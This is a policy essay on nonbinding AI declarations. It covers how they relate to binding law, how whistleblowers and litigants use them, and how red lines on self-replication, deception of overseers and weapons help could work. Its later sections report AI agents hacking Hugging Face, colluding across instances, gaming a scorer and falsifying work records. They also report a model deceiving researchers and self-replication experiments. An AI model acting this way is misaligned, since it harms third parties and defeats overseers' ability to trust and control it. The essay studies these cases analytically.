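Even if a declaration provokes nobody, it might satisfy people who would otherwise have pressed for a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), by Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz, reports experiments on American voters, environmental activists and government officials. When companies adopted modest voluntary programs, all three groups became less interested in strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. Missing signatures could therefore be useful in one respect, because people can see from them that the voluntary text isn't enough.

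The White House accord fits this charge well. According to Stan, it has no penalties or timeline, and Semafor and Politico reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg proposed and drafted it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to a series of safety failures. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves. His adviser David Sacks credited the companies with accepting responsibility, while Amodei, who also signed, called the accord only a start.

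But the administration had opposed new rules before the accord existed, so it is hard to name a law that the accord displaced. The accord also says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering doing so.

Forests are a better-known case that supports the sceptics. Some governments wanted the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio to produce a forest treaty, but the summit adopted a statement of principles, labelled in its title as not legally binding. More than thirty years later, there is no global forest treaty. However, Malaysia, India and other countries had opposed a treaty, so the statement may have been the most that governments could agree on.

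On the other hand, a nonbinding text that fails can still speed up a later treaty. In 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency published nonbinding guidelines on what governments should tell one another about radioactive releases that might cross borders. The guidelines didn't make the Soviet Union warn its neighbors when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. But the disaster made governments willing to be bound, and negotiators saved time by using the guidelines as a basis for a binding convention on early notification, which governments adopted that September. A voluntary procedure from 1989, under which countries could refuse imports of listed dangerous chemicals, also became a treaty in 1998, without a comparable shock.

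These cases can't show what would have happened without the weaker text, but they suggest that a declaration is more likely to displace a binding rule when governments are already close to adopting one, because it could give them a way to stop short. It can hardly displace anything in the European Union, where AI companies already risk fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover (Euronews, *Contrairement à l'UE, le pacte IA de Trump laisse les entreprises technologiques*, 2026). The Paris signatories also agreed that a clear regulatory framework was needed, which makes it harder for them to present the declaration as a substitute for one.

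### Lowering the risk

Organizers can limit the damage from refusals by asking the most important parties privately before publishing anything. People who know about the requests will still draw conclusions if no text appears, but a private refusal is less conspicuous than a missing name on a published list. Asking privately would be particularly useful before the G20 summit in 2027, to which Britain wants to take international AI norms, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The United States and China both belong to the G20, so a refusal there would be harder to explain away than an absence from Paris. Terman's findings suggest that each country's own partners should make the request.

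The text should set modest requirements at first and stricter ones later. Governments banned smoking in restaurants, cinemas and bars and then in offices, and Acemoglu and Jackson think each step changed what people considered normal before the next. Amodei's proposal to the Security Council would similarly start with narrow agreements, then add ways for governments to verify one another's promises, and then a global alert system. This approach has two problems. Smoking rules tightened over decades, while developers release new models within months, and a first step that everyone signs is also the kind most likely to satisfy people who wanted a law. Including a date for the next step in the text would help with both problems, but the White House accord has no such date.

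A prohibition is least likely to backfire when violations are still rare. Drafters should therefore probably publish a prohibition on AI help with biological weapons now. It is already late to prohibit models from deceiving their testers, so drafters would do better to forbid something narrower that most developers still avoid, such as releasing a model after tests have shown that it hides its abilities from overseers.

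## Nonbinding rules in the hands of employees, whistleblowers and campaigners

People who never signed a declaration can still use it against those who did. An engineer who thinks a company is about to skip an important safety test can usually say only that skipping it looks dangerous, and a manager can dismiss that as one person's worry. If the company has publicly promised to run such tests, the engineer can quote the promise. The argument is then partly about whether the company keeps its word, and the engineer looks loyal to the company rather than difficult.

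A published text also helps objectors find each other. People with slightly different worries may never discover that they agree, but they can all cite the same sentence, and so can journalists, legislators and campaigners. This can work even if managers don't care about the declaration, but it requires people who know about a breach and are willing to report it. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, people become unwilling to report breaches of a rule that most people break.

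### The Helsinki monitors

The best-known example is the Helsinki Final Act, which the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every other European state signed on 1 August 1975. The signatories agreed not to treat it as a treaty. The Soviet government wanted the others to accept Europe's postwar borders, and in return it accepted a principle of respect for human rights and made promises about travel and divided families.

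Soviet newspapers printed the whole text of the Helsinki Final Act, so citizens could read what their government had promised. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded a group in Moscow to collect reports of violations and send them to the governments that had signed it. Similar groups appeared in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia within a year. In Czechoslovakia, about 240 people signed Charter 77, which asked the government to keep its promises on human rights.

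The political scientist Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that this activity helped bring down communist rule. The monitors gave Western officials specific cases to raise, and the officials could cite the Final Act as their reason for raising them. US Representative Millicent Fenwick met dissidents in Moscow in August 1975 and then proposed a commission to monitor compliance, which Congress created the next year. The signatories also held review meetings, where Soviet diplomats had to listen to complaints they had previously dismissed as interference.

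Soviet authorities punished the monitors severely for this. A court sentenced Orlov in 1978 to seven years in a labor camp and five in internal exile. The Moscow group disbanded in 1982, when only three of its members were still free. Most of the improvement came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. Western governments then used the review meeting in Vienna to press for the release of political prisoners, but Gorbachev also faced a failing economy and had his own reasons to want better relations with the West.

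Dissidents were active before the Helsinki Final Act, and those in Moscow already had a text to quote. In 1965, they held up signs asking the government to respect the Soviet constitution. Charter 77 also relied on two binding human rights covenants that Czechoslovakia had just published in its own law register. The Final Act mainly added a foreign audience entitled to ask questions. The Helsinki case is good evidence that people can organize around a nonbinding text, but weaker evidence that such a text makes a government behave better.

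### Allies abroad

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described the same route in other countries in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). When a government ignores its citizens, they contact groups abroad, which persuade foreign governments or international organizations to pressure it. Keck and Sikkink called this the boomerang pattern. One tactic they identified, accountability politics, is holding powerful people to principles they have publicly endorsed.

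One case is Argentina, where the military government that took power in 1976 secretly abducted and killed thousands of people. Exiles and relatives of the disappeared supplied information to Amnesty International and to officials in Washington. The Carter administration cut military aid and held up export financing, which it agreed to release if Argentina let the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights visit. The commission arrived in September 1979. Disappearances fell sharply, but much of the fall came before the visit, and by then the army had largely destroyed the armed groups it was fighting.

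Keck and Sikkink thought such campaigns needed a target vulnerable to pressure and worked best when the harm was bodily, the victims were identifiable, and the causal chain from the culprit to the harm was short. Most AI red lines fit these conditions poorly because they have no identifiable victims yet. Incidents in which AI agents break into other organizations' computers fit better, since the developer is known and the affected organization can complain.

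### When treaties help local groups

Selected cases can't show how often the mechanism works. Beth Simmons tried to find out in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), combining statistics from many countries with case studies to examine whether governments treated people better after ratifying the main treaties on civil rights, women, children and torture. To separate a treaty's effect from a government's prior good intentions, she used factors that should affect whether a country ratifies but not how it treats people, such as how many of its neighbors had ratified and how difficult its ratification procedure was. That assumption is questionable because neighboring countries often improve together for other reasons.

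Simmons found that the effects depended heavily on domestic politics. Ratifying the torture convention was followed by better treatment mainly in countries that were partly democratic or moving toward democracy. Ratification made little difference in stable autocracies or long-established democracies. The treaty on women's rights was associated with more schooling for girls, but its effects were generally weaker in countries with an official religion.

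Her explanation is that people campaign when they have both something to gain and some chance of success. The following numbers are invented, and in each row the treaty raises the chance of success by half:

| Country | Gain from winning | Chance of winning, without and with the treaty | Expected gain, without and with the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable autocracy | 100 | 1%, 1.5% | 1, 1.5 |
| Partly democratic | 60 | 20%, 30% | 12, 18 |
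| Stable democracy | 10 | 60%, 90% | 6, 9 |

If a campaign imposes a burden of 15 on its organizers, the treaty changes what they do only in the partly democratic country. In an autocracy the burden would also be much greater, as it was for Orlov.

Eric Posner replied that the improvements Simmons found were small and limited to certain treaties and countries. The treaties she studied were also binding, which let local groups go to court. Without courts, outside pressure or freedom to organize, a written rule may do little for objectors except draw police attention to them. The Soviet monitors had no independent courts and no right to organize, but they had foreign support and still waited about a decade.

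Employees of American AI companies are in some ways like the people in Simmons's middle group. They can turn to courts and newspapers, and they have a lot to gain because few binding rules on dangerous AI exist yet. But objecting could end a very well-paid career, and an engineer on a work visa could lose the right to stay in the country.

### Protection for people who speak up

In the Paris text published by the Government of the Netherlands, policy makers commit to offering "secure and confidential channels" so that whistleblowers, including employees and "other relevant stakeholders", can report concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Developers promised less, recognizing the importance of reporting lines that protect internal researchers and committing to work on a clear governance structure. Since the United States did not sign, most employees of OpenAI, Anthropic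 and Microsoft have no such promise from their own government.

Some employees can rely on a binding law instead. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, forbids developers of the most computationally demanding models from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the act. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

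The protection is narrow. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who notices something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The employee must also be reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The act protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people with authority inside the company, but not to a newspaper or an outside research group.

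SB 53 can also give nonbinding standards legal force. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they incorporate international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Each company chooses what to include in its framework, but if one included a promise from the Paris Declaration, an employee who reported a breach of that promise would be reporting a breach of California law.

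In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. The EU's whistleblower directive, which forbids retaliation, is scheduled to cover such reports from 2 August 2026. An employee in San Francisco could also use the channel, much as Soviet dissidents sent their reports abroad, but would find it hard to enforce European employment protection against an American employer.

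The United States has no comparable federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025, but Congress had still not regulated AI in November 2026, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, so state protections may not be secure either.

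### What AI employees have quoted

AI researchers have more power over their employers than most workers because the best are scarce. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticized. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. The company attributed its positions to what it saw in its own technology, and it had other reasons to change, including a public backlash against AI.

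In July 2026, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the largest employee statement of the period. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Before it appeared, each signatory might have believed that few employees of rival companies agreed.

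Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed, so it was hardly a revolt against management. The signatories asked for international tools rather than for anyone to keep a promise, and they did not quote any international declaration, although the Beijing red lines and the Seoul commitments had existed for two years.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired on 1 October, demanded that it honor Sam Altman's public commitment of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. This is what Keck and Sikkink call accountability politics, but the promise was the company's own and less than a month old.

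The dismissals also show the risk of objecting. The three told reporters that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety. The company disputed this and said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). In their letter, Korbak and colleagues denied leaking to the press and argued that the company was still developing its rules for working with outsiders during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that employees could no longer tell what might get them fired. Whichever side is right, employees may conclude that they can't tell either. Five weeks later, OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration, which includes language about protecting internal researchers.

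At Google, the dispute was over the company's AI principles. Two researchers, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 over its military work. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (roughly, "I feel ashamed of my work"; Wang Zhicheng, 2026), a Chinese report on the BBC's interviews with them, reports that the principles promise human oversight and conformity with international law and human rights. Liguori no longer trusted the company to follow its stated values. International rules were thus part of the dispute through a corporate document that mentions them in general terms.

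The resignations did not undo the contract, which lets the Pentagon use Google's models for any lawful government purpose. It also says that the models should not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control", wording that leaves much open to interpretation. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director had already resigned in June over Pentagon contracts. Alex Turner, another researcher who left, fought the deal from inside the company. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he complains that powerful people and institutions failed to keep their ethical promises under pressure, and that no one evaluated the framework he proposed. Google told the BBC that it reviews such contracts against its AI principles and forbids retaliation.

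Staff had more success with a smaller demand, the freedom to speak, which costs Google much less than losing a Pentagon contract. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) describes a letter about the dangers of AI that current and former employees of the two companies published in June 2024. They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that kept former staff from criticizing them. Liguori told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticizing Google for the rest of her life, but she spoke anyway. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that her challenge helped force Google to reverse its policy of gagging former staff.

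Campaigners outside the companies have made more direct use of an international text. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March but published detailed safety information only weeks later. The company replied that it was keeping its commitments. The letter can't have prompted Google to publish the information, which was already out, but the parliamentarians could make this accusation only because Google had signed the commitments.

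Employees have good reason to quote their company's own promise before a declaration, because the promise is usually more specific and managers can't say that it was meant for somebody else. A declaration may therefore be most useful to staff after someone has copied its terms into company policy, which is the kind of internalization Koh describes in governments.

### The November lawsuits

Campaigners and governments can also sue companies over their own statements. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and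 deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

These resemble the Beijing red lines, but Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by quoting the defendants' own leaders rather than the scientists. Its first pages cite Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could permanently destroy humanity. Such warnings help to show that the companies knew of the danger, but not that anyone promised to stop.

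Three of the four plaintiffs, and one of the legal groups representing them, had endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March, alongside unions, religious organizations and other campaign groups. A shared text can bring allies together, but these groups work in the same field and could easily have met without it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days later, and this case does depend on assurances. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly told the public that it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it failed to follow its own internal policies. The case centers on the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's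 *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Bonta also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control. Speaking out may therefore achieve something even if managers ignore the warning, because a prosecutor can later use it as evidence. OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The courts have not yet decided either case.

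The Paris Declaration could not have been central to California's case, since OpenAI signed it four months after the attack, but it could matter in a later one. California forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and a practice can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. In Kasky v. Nike (2002), the state's supreme court allowed a suit over Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike settled for $1.5 million before any court decided whether the statements were false. By the same reasoning, a developer that promised in Paris to disclose known risks and then hid one might face a similar suit.

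The state is better placed than a campaign group to bring such a claim. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organization may qualify if it diverted resources to respond to a threat to its mission, which may help the nonprofits.

A nonbinding text can also help define reasonable care. In a negligence case, a court asks what precautions a sensible company would have taken. Common industry practice is evidence of this but doesn't settle the question. In a 1932 American case, the owners of two tugboats without working radios lost even though most of their competitors' boats lacked them too. If nine AI companies have promised to be able to shut down their models, a plaintiff can argue that the precaution is feasible and well known, even against a company that did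 not sign. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT includes two negligence counts.

A court in The Hague went further with an international text in 2021, when it used the UN's nonbinding principles on business and human rights to interpret the duty of care that Shell owed under Dutch law. It considered the principles relevant whether or not Shell had endorsed them, and ordered the company to cut its carbon emissions by 45 percent by 2030. An appeals court canceled the order in 2024 because it could not establish which percentage applied to Shell, but agreed that the company had a duty to limit its emissions. A judge would have much less to work with in the AI texts of 2026 because they are so heavily qualified.

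Like the antitrust suit over slowing AI, these cases give companies a reason to promise less or not to sign. If a court enforces a promise, the penalty comes from ordinary law, so the declaration changes conduct only with the help of a sanction.

### Where nobody can quote the rule

Objectors lack most of these tools in countries without independent courts or a free press. By signing the Paris Declaration, Bahrain promised whistleblowers a safe channel, but an engineer there would be unwise to rely on that promise, because the government dissolved the main opposition party in 2016 and shut the country's only independent newspaper a year later.

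China matters far more because it has leading AI developers. Its workers can't form independent unions, and the government controls the press and the courts, but protest is still possible. In 2019, Chinese programmers used GitHub, an American website for sharing code, to complain about companies that expected them to work from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, and quoted Chinese labor law. Several Chinese companies' browsers blocked the page, while employees of Microsoft, which owns GitHub, published a letter of support. In 2021, China's supreme court declared such schedules illegal.

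The programmers were citing binding national law. The government also had its own reasons to restrain technology companies, and the ruling came during a wider campaign against them. An engineer who accused a Chinese laboratory of breaking an international red line would have neither binding law nor the government's interests on their side, and officials might treat the accusation as a leak of state secrets. Foreign allies would also have little leverage. The United States could withhold export financing from Argentina, but it already restricts China's access to advanced chips for other reasons and would be unlikely to relax those limits in return for better treatment of a whistleblower.

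A declaration signed by every major developer would therefore put uneven pressure on them. Employees in California and London could quote it, but it would be of little use to most of their counterparts in Beijing. Companies in open countries could reasonably complain that only they would face consequences for breaking it. The pressure also weakens inside open countries when work is classified, because employees can't report a breach that their company can't see. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon was using its AI.

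## Self-replication, deception of overseers and weapons assistance, case by case

The Beijing scientists' red lines describe the conduct of AI systems, but they are addressed to the people who build, sell, use and regulate those systems. If a developer includes the text of a prohibition in a model's training, the model may behave differently, but the developer is still the one responding to the declaration.

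The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an essay to which Stuart Russell contributed, separates forbidden uses of AI from forbidden behaviors. A limit on police use of video surveillance is a rule about use, and the officers who hear it are the people who might break it. A rule about behavior applies to the AI system, even when the user's request is legitimate. An engineer may fully agree that models must not deceive their testers and still build one that does.

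Suppose half of all developers try hard to prevent deception, and a declaration raises that share to 70 percent. If trying hard cuts the chance that a model is deceptive from 40 to 5 percent, the average chance across developers falls by 7 percentage points, from 22.5 to 15.5. If trying hard cuts that chance only from 40 to 30 percent, the average falls by 2 points, from 35 to 33. The declaration persuades the same number of developers in both cases, but it achieves much less when they don't know how to comply.

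A developer that can't prevent a model from doing what a prohibition forbids can still decide not to release the model, or not to build it. Whether the developer can comply therefore depends partly on how much it is willing to give up.

Five questions help show what a declaration could do about each kind of conduct: whether the prohibition is clear, whether a breach can be detected and by whom, whether the violator gains from it, whether the addressee can comply, and whether people already disapprove of the conduct. Existing disapproval matters because a declaration tells people little if everyone already disapproves, and probably won't last if hardly anyone does.

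### Self-replication

The Beijing statement rules out any system that can copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Suppose a company lets an AI agent run its website and add computers when traffic grows, and the agent starts a second copy of itself to handle a rush of customers. The company gave general permission, but nobody approved this particular copy or helped to make it. Because the statement requires assistance as well as approval, the agent seems to be prohibited, although many engineers would consider this kind of copying routine.

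Other definitions set different conditions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an agent as self-replicating if it puts a complete working copy of itself on other machines "without human supervision". If an engineer watched the website agent without helping, that would count as supervision but would not meet the Beijing condition. The World Economic Forum essay says that systems must not copy themselves autonomously, but does not specify whether advance permission makes a difference.

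None of these texts specifies whose approval counts. A criminal who deliberately released a self-copying model would have given it explicit approval and assistance, so a literal reader could conclude that the model hadn't crossed the Beijing line. The scientists surely didn't intend this. A drafter could fix it by naming who may give permission, such as the developer or the owner of every machine involved.

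The Beijing line also covers a system that creates new systems as capable as itself. At a closed meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, summarized in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, some pointed out that developers already use AI to train and improve other AI. Because this process is continuous, companies could always dispute where a limit on it fell. Requiring a human signature would help only if the person signing understood the decision. The experts raised this concern about military officers, who may approve whatever a machine recommends, but a manager at an AI company could do the same.

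Because the scientists chose to forbid an ability, measuring it is important, and the results have changed quickly. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on tasks a self-copying system would need to do, from obtaining money and computing power to staying in place once installed. The models completed many of the separate tasks but posed no credible threat. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* described what it called the first experiment to combine breaking into a computer with copying over everything the model needs to run.

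In October, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole self-replication process in simplified tests. They found that much smaller models, which might run on cheap household devices, could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026. Copies spread across household devices might take days to double in number, but they would be hard to stop because they could not be switched off from one central place.

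The tests were easier than real conditions. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from the same month, is more cautious. It compares two 2025 studies with conflicting results and finds a substantial gap between completing separate tasks and replicating under realistic conditions. The newer experiments have narrowed that gap considerably, but they can't show how a model would fare against the defenses the testers removed.

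Whether developers have already crossed the Beijing line depends on which test counts. GLM-5.2 has crossed it if a simplified test is enough. Jie Tang, the founder of its developer, Z.ai, signed the 2025 appeal for red lines, but he broke no promise because the appeal did not name any forbidden acts. The Beijing scientists had wanted reliable tests for each line before there was a serious risk of crossing it, but in this case the ability appeared before there was any agreement on how to measure it.

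Anthropic's rules have moved in the other direction. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the company's safety policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint that didn't require them, and the 2026 version dropped it from that set of triggers. There may be good reasons for this, since a model that can copy itself but never tries to is less worrying than one that tries, and other thresholds may catch the same models. Still, the change suggests that developers don't agree that the ability itself is unacceptable, because even a company that takes the danger seriously enough to measure it no longer treats the ability alone as a reason for those safeguards.

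There seems to be agreement against uncontrolled copying by AI systems. No company sells it, and the Asilomar principles of 2017, which thousands of researchers and executives endorsed, called for strict controls on systems that could rapidly copy themselves. But the ability to self-copy depends on skills that customers pay for, such as managing servers, installing software and finding security flaws, so a developer can't easily remove it and keep the product.

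A developer can restrict what a model is able to reach, for example by keeping it away from its own weights, but only while the developer runs the model. Once a company has published the weights, anyone can remove the restrictions, and the company can't recall the copies, whatever it later promises. Open models are also the easiest for outsiders to check, which is how Anthropic's researchers could test a competitor's. As a result, the breaches outsiders can most easily detect are often ones the developer can no longer correct.

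### Deception of overseers

The Beijing line on deception depends on whether a system can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other red lines, regardless of its intent. A model that tried and failed to mislead its testers would therefore stay within the line, while one so erratic that testers kept misjudging it might not. Under this test, nobody has to prove what a machine intended, but it fits oddly with the usual worry about systems that hide their aims. The experts whose discussion The Future Society summarized were concerned about models that behave differently when they detect that they are being observed.

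Two incidents disclosed in July 2026 show why it is hard to leave intent out of a prohibition. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability, and many of them had recognized in their reasoning that this was outside their task. Anthropic's models also reached real companies' systems during testing. But Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding with the company that helped run the evaluation, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise. A victim could hardly have told the two cases apart, even though people had misinformed Anthropic's models.

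Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to study the first incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scoring worked. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work, and about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

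Although this is one of the best-documented cases there is, it is hard to say whether it breached the Beijing line. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which is neither a designer nor a regulator, but designers rely on the score. If the agents had succeeded, OpenAI would have overestimated their ability to carry out cyberattacks, which is one of the other red lines. The scientists probably had in mind a system that hides an ability, but their words also cover one that exaggerates it. The line also applies only to systems that mislead "consistently", and small falsifications in 7 percent of transcripts may or may not meet that condition.

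Successful deception also goes unreported. Suppose 10 models in 100 deceive their testers, and the tests expose 6 of them. Four deceptive models remain among the 94 that pass. If the next generation is no more inclined to deceive but is better at it, the tests might expose only 2 of the 10, leaving 8 among the 98 that pass. Known breaches would have fallen by two thirds while undetected ones doubled. A fall in reported cases after a declaration against deception could therefore mean that developers had complied or that their models had become harder to catch.

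The July attack was not well hidden, yet Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of it while it was under way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehavior to realize that its own models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the attack, had so many long transcripts to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

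Deception can sometimes be detected. In May 2026 METR published a report on agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which shared nonpublic information. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases inventing results or trying to hide what they had done. Outsiders learned of many of these incidents only because the companies cooperated. A company that expected condemnation for every incident might cooperate less, so a prohibition that shames developers for having deceptive models could leave everyone knowing less about those models.

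Developers gain little from being deceived by their own models, but they do gain from models that keep working on hard tasks. One of the models in the July attack was an internal OpenAI system that the company called highly persistent. The persistence customers want is plausibly close to the trait that led agents to cheat when they had no honest way to succeed, though the investigation doesn't prove this. A developer in a hurry can also benefit from not looking too closely, because a model that hides its faults passes its tests and goes on sale sooner.

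Even a developer that checks its models closely can't promise success. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments, and that researchers thought better security alone wouldn't prevent another incident. The difference between choosing to comply and being able to comply matters most here. A developer can sincerely promise to try, but nobody knows how to ensure that no model will ever deceive its overseers.

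A developer can instead cancel a model's release, as OpenAI did in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release that October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of staying within authorized limits and one of reporting what it had done.

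OpenAI could not make the model honest enough in time, but it measured the problem and held back the release. This was a kind of compliance, and it had a real commercial cost, but it fell short of what the Beijing scientists asked for. A company can still use an unreleased model internally, and the July attack came from models running inside OpenAI. There is also no visible sign that any declaration influenced the decision. OpenAI had its own standards and was under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident. Tests like these also catch only deception that occurs during testing.

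The leaders' Call for Control in September expressed concern about systems that circumvent testing safeguards, and no developer defends such systems. But people haven't settled how much deception should stop a release. If a model misreports its actions once in a thousand tasks, some developers would withhold it and others would sell it with a warning. A declaration that deception is wrong wouldn't help them decide whether to release it.

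### Weapons assistance

The prohibition on helping with weapons has the strongest legal support of the three. The biological and chemical weapons conventions forbid states to help others acquire these weapons and oblige them to stop people under their jurisdiction from making them. UN Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all UN members to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as well as assistance with such attempts. A company executive who knowingly helped a terrorist obtain such a weapon would therefore be committing a crime in most countries, whatever tool the executive used.

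The treaties distinguish weapons work from science mainly by purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention allows a laboratory to keep dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes such as developing vaccines, in quantities that fit those purposes. An inspector or a court can ask a scientist what the work was for and examine the evidence. An AI model usually has only what the user types, and a user with bad intentions can lie. The World Economic Forum essay says a red line should be clear, obviously justified and universal, but acknowledges that this one is hard to define because effective advice depends on the user's intent and knowledge. For example, a beginner may learn a missing step from a paragraph that contains nothing new to an expert.

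Some drafts make the difficulty worse. The Future Society reports that participants at the London meeting discussed forbidding any response with information that could assist malicious actors in developing such weapons. Read literally, that would cover much of university chemistry. The Beijing wording is better because it forbids a *substantial* increase in someone's ability to design a weapon. Researchers could at least test for that by comparing people who have AI help with people who don't.

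Hong and colleagues ran such an experiment with 153 novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026). They randomly assigned participants to work with AI models or with only the internet. Only about 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group finished the core set of biology tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences could also have been due to chance.

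This is the most direct kind of evidence, and it is reassuring about those models, but it doesn't rule out a substantial effect. With about 76 people in each group, a trial would fail to detect a true doubling of the success rate, from 6 to 12 percent, at least three times in four. The models also date from mid-2025, and developers have released several much more capable generations since. When a trial takes months to run and publish, its results will usually apply to models that companies have already replaced.

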